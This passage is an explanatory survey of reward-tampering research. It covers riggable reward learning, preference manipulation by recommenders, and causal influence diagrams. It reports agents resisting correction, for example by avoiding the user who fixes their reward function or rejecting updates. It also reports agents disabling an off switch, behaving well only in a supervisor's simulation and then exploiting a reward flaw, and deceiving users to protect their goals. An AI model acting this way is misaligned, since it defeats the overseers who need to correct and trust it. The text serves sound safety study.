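The value of the action then reduces to $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which no longer contains the observed reward. The agent can still learn. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief that there is milk in it, but seeing milk should.

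The designers do not have to list the ways of tampering, but they do need a prior C that agrees with B whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B using a few states that the designers know to be free of tampering. In a toy model with 20 states and 10 candidate functions, two such states were enough. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the agent bound by the consistency condition could choose only states with a working sensor.

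The condition removes the incentive to tamper without ruling out all tampering. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the condition because both candidate reward functions give 0 there. If the prior were 1/2 for each candidate, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would also satisfy it in the lost position, since each reading would keep its probability of 1/2. The agent would then become certain of the wrong function. An agent that acts only once cannot exploit this mistake, but one that keeps acting might. The theorem covers only a single action, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences open.

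### Uninfluenceable and unriggable processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that takes n actions and receives n observations. Together these form a complete history $h_n$, and a reward function R gives each complete history a total score. A learning process ρ is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | $h_n$, ρ) to each reward function, given a complete history. The definition is broad enough to include learning from ratings, demonstrations or spoken instructions. With a prior ξ over environments μ, the value of a policy π is

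$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R(h_n)$$

The history appears twice in the inner sum. It determines the score R($h_n$) and how much weight each R receives. The agent can therefore raise the total by doing well on the likely reward functions or by producing a history that gives more weight to an easy one. Gains from either method count the same, so the agent has an incentive to influence its feedback. If learning ended before the agent began to act, only the first method would remain.

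One way to remove the second option is to make learning a matter of discovering facts. *Uninfluenceable agents*, an early post on the idea, describes a process whose outcome depends only on some fact that the agent can't control. In the 2020 definition, a process is uninfluenceable for a prior ξ if there is a rule η that gives a distribution over reward functions in each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

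The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

A weaker property concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the expected reward function after a complete history, which is the average of all the reward functions weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable for ξ if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

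is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see this, write $e_\eta(\mu)$ for the expected reward function in environment μ and substitute the first definition into the second:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)\,e_\eta(\mu) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)\,e_\eta(\mu)$$

The two sides are equal because a Bayesian agent's current probability for an environment equals the probability it expects to assign later, averaged over what it might observe. This holds whatever policy the agent follows, and the right-hand side does not depend on the policy, as unriggability requires.

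For an unriggable process, this common average also defines an expected reward function $e_\rho(h_m)$ for partial histories. Suppose the agent now takes an action a and observes o. Policies that begin with a have the same average as all the others, so

$$e_\rho(h_m) = \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_m a o)$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The agent's belief about its reward function is a martingale, since one observation may change it a great deal but no action changes it on average. Everitt and Hutter's consistency condition guarantees this property for a single action.

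### Asking a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become, and that parent's answer decides it. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because banking is the easier career to succeed in. The four possible worlds are BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. The expected reward of asking each parent depends on the child's prior over these worlds.

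| Prior | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four worlds, 1/4 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

When the parents always agree, the right career is a fact about the world, and either parent can reveal it.

When all four worlds are equally likely, no suitable rule η exists, because it would have to assign contradictory probabilities in BD. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain equally likely and the child is certain of banking, so η must give banking a probability of 1 in BD. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain equally likely and the child is certain of medicine, so η must also give medicine a probability of 1 in BD. The right career in a world where the parents disagree therefore depends on which parent the child asks.

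With BD certain, the child already knows both answers, and choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career.

A general formula covers all three priors. The expected reward of asking a parent is 1 plus 9 times the probability that this parent says "banker". The advantage of asking the mother is therefore

$$9\,\big(P(BD) - P(DB)\big)$$

This is what the child can gain by rigging the answer. It vanishes only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

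### Why unriggable is not enough

The child with four equally likely worlds has no reason to prefer one parent's answer, but may have another reason to ask one parent rather than the other. *Reward function learning: the learning process* describes a household robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether it should cook or wash. The infant answers at random, and the robot considers the adult equally likely to give either answer, so the process is unriggable. The infant is one square closer, so the optimal robot saves a step by asking the infant and does what the infant says.

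Armstrong and colleagues give a more worrying example. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black in chess. Normally the agent receives a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it receives 1 if its side loses. With or without the swap, the agent has a 1/2 chance of ending up with the function that rewards a white win. The process is therefore unriggable, but the agent still prefers to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games by trying, can always lose on purpose, and never draws, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

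Unriggability keeps the average reward function fixed, but the agent can still choose which reward function goes with which situation. The sensor that swapped 1 and −1 went undetected for the same reason.

### The partial converse

An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that it has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Their theorem assumes finite sets of actions and observations and a fixed number of steps. Let ρ be unriggable for a prior ξ on a set of environments. Then there exist another set of environments, a prior ξ′ on it and a learning process ρ′ such that:

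- ξ′ gives every observation the same probability as ξ, after any history and action.
- ρ′ has the same expected reward function as ρ for every complete history.
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments. The equivalent process isn't unique and can look odd. For the child with four equally likely worlds, one version keeps the same worlds but assigns BB 1.5 times the banker reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor reward function, and assigns BD and DB the average of the banker and doctor reward functions.

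*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive version, in which a ghost has an opinion about the right career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are now only two worlds, one for each opinion. The child has the same chance of hearing each answer as before, but by asking, the child now learns a fact that was settled in advance.

The two stories differ once the child learns more. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which raises the probability that she will say "banker" to 0.9, while the father's stays at 0.5. If their answers are independent, BD now has a probability of 0.45 and DB has 0.05, so asking the mother is worth 3.6 more than asking the father, and the process has become riggable. In the other story, finding the ghost's diary would change both parents' expected answers equally, so the process would remain unriggable. A process that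 is unriggable only because some probabilities happen to match will therefore tend to become riggable as the agent learns about the people who instruct it.

The theorem also offers limited protection, because ρ and its uninfluenceable equivalent ρ′ have the same expected reward function for every history and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The chess agent still swaps under ρ′. Suppose a hidden fact determines which colour ought to win. If the agent does nothing, the coin assigns it that colour, and if it takes the swapping action, the coin assigns it the other one. All the observations have the same probabilities as before, and the reward function depends only on the hidden fact, but the agent still swaps and then loses on purpose. Whether a process counts as uninfluenceable thus depends on the environments in the prior, so the label is reassuring only if those environments describe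 cause and effect correctly.

### Accepting less under every reward function

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower than an alternative under every reward function. Suppose the child knows that the world is BD and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the mother yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But under the banker function alone, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10, and under the doctor function alone, the scores are 0 and 1. The child would still ask the mother at any penalty below 9, which is the full gain from rigging.

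The household robot shows the same behaviour when it can set its own reward function with levers. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then walk to the lever that selects cooking, solely to make the earlier work count. This earns 0.8. Stopping after cooking would have scored 0.95 by the cooking function. It would also have scored higher by the washing function, because each extra step subtracts 0.05 under both.

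Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty from a given history if some other policy is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function that the process could ever select. They prove that the optimal policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling is a one-to-one map that replaces each reward function with another and preserves weighted averages. The theorem therefore does not imply that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice without relabelling.

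In the construction with two reward functions, action a makes the agent adopt the first function and action b makes it adopt the second. The functions are relabeled so that the first gives a reward of 1 after a and 2 after b, while the second gives −1 after a and 0 after b. The agent compares 1 for taking a with 0 for taking b and chooses a, although both functions give more reward after b. The theorem shows that no riggable process is safe for all choices of rewards, but a particular riggable process may do little harm with the rewards it has.

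### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They fix a default policy $\pi_0$ and define the right reward function as the one that the original process would have selected if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function a person will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can forge the letter by writing its own reward function. If we instead tell it to maximise the function the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging the letter is pointless, because a forgery gives the agent no information about that function.

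If the child's default is to ask the mother, the right career in the BD world is banking, whatever the child does. The child can therefore ask the father to avoid the penalty, ignore his answer and keep the full 10. The counterfactual agents in Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld test similarly skipped a pointless question. If the chess agent's default is to do nothing, the swap no longer changes its reward function, provided that its prior treats the coin's result as independent of the swap, which is not the case in the hidden-fact story.

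The main practical drawback is that people can no longer correct the agent as it works. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle much more in advance, including the default policy, what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The agent must also predict feedback from a situation that never occurs. Nobody can observe that feedback, so a mistake in the agent's model of it may never be discovered.

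An uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one. *Reward function learning: the learning process* points out that a process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite. The post says that some rigging may be worth accepting in exchange for useful human feedback, and suggests research on how to measure and limit it. In the child's case, if the probabilities of BD and DB differ by at most 0.01, rigging can gain at most 0.09. Setting a comparable limit for feedback from real people would require knowing how far an agent could shift their answers.

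An agent that cannot influence its own reward function may still gain by tampering with someone else's feedback. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagines two people, each with an AI assistant, who disagree about which vaccines to make. One assistant can poison the other person so that the rival assistant never learns what that person wants. Ward proposes giving assistants a prior that all humans value similar things. Each assistant could then learn about its own goal from the other person's choices, so it would have a reason not to interfere with those choices. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this would work only temporarily, because an assistant that has learned its goal no longer needs the evidence. Ward acknowledged the problem but still thought an assumption of this type was the right kind of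 solution.

### When the agent can change what people want

The examples so far had a right answer for the agent to learn, such as the judge's scoring or the mother's opinion. But people's preferences change, and an agent that works with people may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover this. In its model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. The agent's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world.

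In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. With his natural preferences, Bob rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at 100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Over H steps, showing him conspiracies every time yields

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

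This is positive for any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective, because they add up people's clicks, whatever state of mind those people are in when they click.

They also prove a more general result for finite, deterministic problems with two reward functions, where one action permanently switches the person from the first to the second. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average after the switch, judged by the new function, than any policy can earn without it, judged by the old one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises the ratings given at the time will make the switch. As in the camera test, the agent takes a loss once and gains at every later step.

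A shorter planning horizon can remove some incentives to influence people, but it creates others. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately but makes users trust the system less later. A system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences that judge the outcome | Main flaw |
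|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those held at the start | Can lock them in, or make the person miserable by fulfilling them |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward influence |
| Those held at each moment, if the AI leaves their course unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
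| Those held at each moment, with no planning ahead | Weakens the system and still permits clickbait |
| One privileged set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The fourth row resembles the counterfactual construction with inaction as the default. Under that construction, an assistant can't alter the standard by which it judges outcomes, but it can still have a reason to alter the person it assists. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. Without the AI, he would never pursue poetry and would keep the ambition. An assistant that judges outcomes by that ambition will urge him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is.

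The last row gives a worst-case guarantee. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, they choose one that no other beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. No possible version of the person is then worse off, in expectation, than if the system had done nothing. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable by this definition, and it is the only such policy in Bob's case. The guarantee also requires defining inaction, which is hard for a system that people already use every day.

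### Influence that people want

One objection to such caution is that people often want a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a milder case, in which designers reworded the questions they used to collect human preferences. The learned reward function improved when the wording led people to judge behaviour by the change in expected return, but it did not improve consistently when the wording emphasised regret. The designers chose this influence and could check its effect against a known reward function, and both safeguards are missing when an agent influences people to raise its own score.

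Freezing people's preferences also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. It also warns that assistants may acquire a hidden incentive to make users' preferences more predictable, and that people are more likely to trust a well-aligned assistant, which gives the assistant more influence over them.

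In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that a rule requiring every possible version of a person to agree would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that the system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person. The system breaks one of these limits, reflective endorsement, if the person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end, would have much preferred some readily available alternative.

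This allows for education and therapy, but it doesn't protect Bob, who is glad to have become a conspiracy theorist. Protecting him depends on the other limits that Kanwal and Tran call for, including one on manipulation, and somebody has to decide how much of each kind of change to tolerate. They present their mathematics as a starting point, and it does not yet give a bound on how much harm a system could do while staying within the limits.

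Applying a rule that permits some preference changes and forbids others requires a way to distinguish them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow a change in moral preferences if it reflects better-formed judgement, and may ignore one that arises because people have stopped weighing all the information in front of them. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing why the preferences changed, which behaviour alone may not reveal. Ward proves that behaviour provides no information about a person's preferences in the extreme case where a manipulator can make the person behave in any way at all and chooses that behaviour independently of what the person wants.

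## Causal diagrams that show whether an agent gains from tampering

To check whether a learning process is riggable, designers need a prior over environments and the probability of every observation in each environment. They rarely know these probabilities, but they often know what can affect what. For example, they may know that a program computes the reward and that the agent can reach the computer running that program. A causal influence diagram records only this kind of knowledge, which is sometimes enough to rule out a tampering incentive.

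### Nodes, arrows and paths

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes represent the agent's actions, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it tries to maximise, and round chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means the node at its tail can directly affect the node at its head. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, means the agent knows the value of the node at its tail when it decides. For the house robot, a minimal diagram has an arrow from the action to the condition of the reward sensor and another from the sensor to the observed reward.

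Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used them to predict what an artificial agent would have an incentive to observe or change. Its test finds the nodes that an agent could benefit from controlling, whether or not it is able to. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) added the requirement that the agent's decision can affect the node. For example, a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks could benefit from controlling the opinions a user held before seeing any posts, but no post can change those. Its posts can change the opinions the user holds afterwards, so it has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive only over those.

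For the formal definition, let d be some action the agent could take, and let $X_d$ be the value that a variable X would have if the agent took it. Now imagine that X has this value while everything that doesn't depend on X stays as it is under the agent's actual choice. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy π\*, this would change its expected utility U given what it knows:

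$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{what the agent knows}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{what the agent knows}]$$

*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X, so $X_d$ equals X, or X cannot affect the utility. In both cases the two sides are equal, whatever the probabilities. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, the paper shows how to choose probabilities and utilities that produce the incentive.

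The test can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but a path shows only that one is possible. The test also can't measure the size of an incentive, which depends on probabilities, rewards and the horizon, because the diagram contains none of these. For example, the same diagram describes the robot with a leaky casing, which gains 20 from tampering, and the robot with a sound casing, which gains nothing.

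Under a second rule, if every path from a node to the utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing the node only by making it more informative. An agent that uses uninfluenceable learning can gain from influencing its feedback only in this way, but Everitt and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper on tampering that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more.

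Researchers still use the path test to compare training methods. *MONA* (2025) applies it to agents that learn from immediate reward and an overseer's approval. When such an agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the state and rewards at that step but not at later steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control states and rewards at every step.

### A reward function within the agent's reach

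The running example in the tampering paper is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its observed reward at time t is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are 1 for $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and −1 for $\theta_{\text{rock}}$. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. Stepping on either of two other tiles flips one parameter between 1 and −1. The designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the user's tile nor visit the parameter tiles, and Everitt and colleagues count either behavior as tampering with the reward function.

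Suppose the grid contains one rock and one diamond, and ignore the time spent walking. An agent that meets the user and leaves the tiles alone can earn a reward of 1 per step by bringing only the diamond. If it avoids the user and steps once on the diamond tile, both parameters equal 1, and it earns 2 per step by bringing both objects. The true reward is then 1 − 1 = 0. The optimal standard agent in the original grid also sets both parameters to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

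The diagram for this problem has a node $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at each time t, and the observed reward depends on both $\Theta_t$ and the state $S_t$. The agent's first action can affect its next reward along two paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The designers want the agent to use the first path, which goes through the positions of the rocks and diamonds. The second path lets the agent gain by tampering with the reward function, unless that function already gives every state the maximum reward.

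### Judging the future by the present reward function

Schmidhuber's solution for agents that could rewrite their own code was to have them evaluate every future outcome with the reward function they have now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, the agent replaces the sum on the left with the one on the right:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

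The agent's action at time k comes too late to change $\Theta_k$, and later reward functions no longer appear in the sum. This removes the direct path from $\Theta_2$ to the reward. But if its reward function changes, the agent will use the new one at the next step, so it may carry rocks to the goal area for a while and then clear them away to make room for diamonds. Whether the agent accepts correction depends on how it deals with this time inconsistency (TI).

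A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in force. This opens an indirect path through the reward function:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

In the simplified grid, the agent starts with a function that gives 1 for the rock and −1 for the diamond, and it scores every outcome by that function. If it keeps the function, it will later bring the rock, which scores 1. If it steps on the diamond tile, it will later bring both objects, which scores 0. If it lets the user correct the function, it will later bring the diamond, which scores −1. The agent therefore avoids the tiles and the user, and collects rocks.

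A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its current reward function will control all its later actions. It expects to bring the rock whether or not it passes the user, so it gains nothing by avoiding the user. In the original grid, it passes the user, receives the correction and then gathers diamonds as intended. The diagram of its objective has no path from later reward functions to the reward.

| Agent | The user and the tiles | Objects brought | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
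|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Avoids the user and steps on the diamond tile | Both | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and leaves the tiles alone | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

In this example the TI-considering agent does worse by the true reward than the agent that rewrites its reward function, because it preserves a mistaken reward function. Its caution would help if the function were already right and the main danger were accidental damage. Trained agents can also resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that in one gridworld an agent trained by a standard method rejected about 95 per cent of updates, while an agent with a goal modified to favour accepting updates accepted about 98 per cent.

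The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction without seeking it. It succeeds in the grid because the user happens to be on its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to make the detour and would keep collecting rocks. If a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, it would have no reason to avoid the tile either. *Agent Incentives* notes that the path test does not cover such side effects. Earlier work by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), describes a similar problem. They found self-modification safe for an agent that judges the future by its current utility function, but an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may modify itself out of indifference.

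These conclusions also depend on arrows that the diagrams leave out:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function and its updates reveal nothing about how the world will respond to actions.
- The reward for a state depends on that state alone, and not on which reward function is in force at the time.

All of these assumptions must hold for preservation to be the TI-considering agent's only reason to influence the reward function. Only the first and last must hold for the TI-ignoring agent to have no reason to influence it. Each assumption can fail in practice. If other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent may also alter its reward function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would give it useful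 information.

The theorem in *Agent Incentives* covers diagrams with a single decision, but the diagrams in the tampering paper have several, and the one for the TI-considering agent treats each step as the choice of a separate agent. The tampering paper's results are claims argued from the diagrams, not theorems. The paper leaves practical algorithms to later work, such as *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), which puts the idea of optimising current utility into practice.

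### Rewards computed from beliefs

An agent that uses its current reward function can still feed that function false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the action to the relation between state and observation, then through the observation to the reward. Replacing later reward functions with the current one doesn't remove this path.

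The agent has some reason not to blind itself, because it needs its observations to plan. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

A reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations could in principle solve the problem. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent steps up once, moves right and then stops. But a designer who can specify the right actions in this detail might as well program them directly.

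Hibbard's proposal to base reward on the agent's model of the world is more practical. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, which summarises what its history implies about the world. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens still believes there is no diamond there, so its reward does not rise. Tracking the real diamonds remains useful because the view can clear again, as it does in the grid when a fifth fake object removes all the others.

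The agent may now gain by altering the model that produces its beliefs. One version of the model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would give 0.9 under one version and 0.1 under the other, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. Further training can cause such a change as easily as tampering can.

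A TI-considering agent may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, and therefore to resist further training, unless the reward function changes to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence later versions of the model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation, and argue that the resulting agent has no incentive for reward-function tampering or input tampering.

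This solution works only if the reward function can interpret the belief state. If it misreads some beliefs as evidence of success, the agent can get undeserved reward by entering those belief states without altering its model. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations does nothing to make it represent whether a task is finished if no possible observation would reveal this. Getting a system to disclose what it knows is a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises with causal influence diagrams.

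### When the diagram is wrong

A causal diagram that omits an arrow can make a dangerous design look safe. *Agent Incentives* proposed a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In the diagram, the user's later opinions do not affect the utility, so the diagram shows no incentive to change them.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that the same diagram fits two different systems. If the designers fitted the user model to past clicks, it may already reflect how people's opinions shift as they read. If people had reacted differently to posts, the click data, the user model and the recommendations would all have been different. In that sense the system adapts to its own influence on people, even though the diagram has no path through their later opinions. *Agent Incentives* had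 warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, perhaps by learning from posts shown individually, but the diagram doesn't show whether the designers did this.

Kenton and colleagues write that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They conclude that the analysis can be trusted only if the rules governing the chance and utility nodes don't depend on the rules governing other nodes. A learned reward function can easily violate this condition, because its training data depend on how people behave.

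Modellers can also put the decision node in the wrong place. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward of each action, and the actor picks the action with the best prediction. If a modeller draws the critic as the only agent, with accurate prediction as its goal, the path test finds no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the whole system is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues attribute this objection to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent test does not apply, but a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentive.

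Their remedy is to derive the diagram from experiments. The experimenter changes how some part of the world works, lets the system adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will learn to go left if the cheese moves, which shows that its choice depends on where the cheese is. For most reinforcement learning systems, the experiment has to include retraining, because a finished policy no longer adapts. Such experiments are feasible in a simulation, but they would be expensive for a large deployed system and could be harmful if they involve changing what people believe.

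A correct diagram describes the world, but the agent plans with its own model, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that rewriting its reward function moves diamonds into the goal area. It then has a reason to rewrite the function even if it uses current-reward-function optimisation, because it expects the rewrite to improve the state. The path test would miss this incentive because the real diagram has no arrow from the reward function to the state.

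### When the agent optimises something else

A diagram represents a stated objective, and a learning algorithm may pursue a different one. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what happens when a supervisor can override an agent's chosen action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action available next. This calculation treats the agent as free to take that next action, so overrides don't affect the values Q-learning eventually learns. Another algorithm, Sarsa, has two versions. One uses the action that was carried out, so it learns to avoid states in which overrides reduce its reward. The other uses the action the agent would have chosen, so it ignores overrides as Q-learning does.

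In one test, the agent could disable an off switch that might stop it before it reached its goal. Q-learning and the second version of Sarsa left the switch alone. The first version of Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high total reward. In another test, drinking whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random. The agents that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the others avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own control, unless the designers represent that damage as part of the environment.

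In a third test, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act in reality. Completing the real task was worth 2 and exploiting a flaw in its reward was worth 3. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the task, with a penalty of 3. In all 100 training runs, the agent trained with the evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious.

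These results suggest that the learning algorithm can determine whether an agent behaves more like a TI-considering or a TI-ignoring one. Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action, so they do not show how a large neural network would behave.

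### Diagrams that include people's beliefs

The rocks-and-diamonds diagrams assume that what the user wants is fixed. If it instead depends on what the user believes, and the agent can change those beliefs, perhaps by telling the user that the diamonds are glass, the diagram needs a new arrow. A TI-considering agent can now protect its reward function by deceiving the user, because a user with false beliefs may never correct that function. An agent that learns the intended reward function directly can gain by changing what the user wants, since it now has control over the fact it is trying to learn. The TI-ignoring agent still has nothing to gain by influencing the user's beliefs about its goal, because it does not take later reward functions into account.

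One proposed remedy has the agent plan as if it could not affect the part of the world that designers want to protect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls a part of the state delicate if it is both easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, as political beliefs might be. The method removes the incentive to control the delicate part without anyone having to specify which beliefs are good. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this general approach as hiding incentives, because the system optimises with a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of the user's state.

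The agent can still influence the delicate state in practice, so the method also assumes stability, meaning that an agent with no systematic incentive to change the state will not harm it. This may be reasonable for a locked safe, which random fiddling is unlikely to open. It is less convincing for a recommender that shows people angry posts only because they already click on them, since the posts may make them angrier even though the system gains nothing from the change.

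## Worst-case loss when rewards may be false

A causal diagram can show that an agent may gain by tampering, but not how much the tampering reduces true reward. Everitt and colleagues introduced the corrupt-reward MDP in 2017 to measure that loss. They used it to work out how well an agent can do when some of the rewards it observes may be false and it does not know which.

### The corrupt-reward MDP

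A corrupt-reward MDP has the usual states, actions and transition function, and a true reward function $\dot R$ that gives every state a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

If the house robot's casing leaks, the corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1, while the one for the kitchen returns the true reward unchanged. The robot sees its current state and the observed reward, but never the true reward. It also knows that its corrupt-reward MDP belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$, but not which MDP in that class it is.

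Let $G(\mu, \pi)$ be the total true reward that policy π can expect over t steps in world μ. The regret of π in that world is

$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} G(\mu, \pi') - G(\mu, \pi)$$

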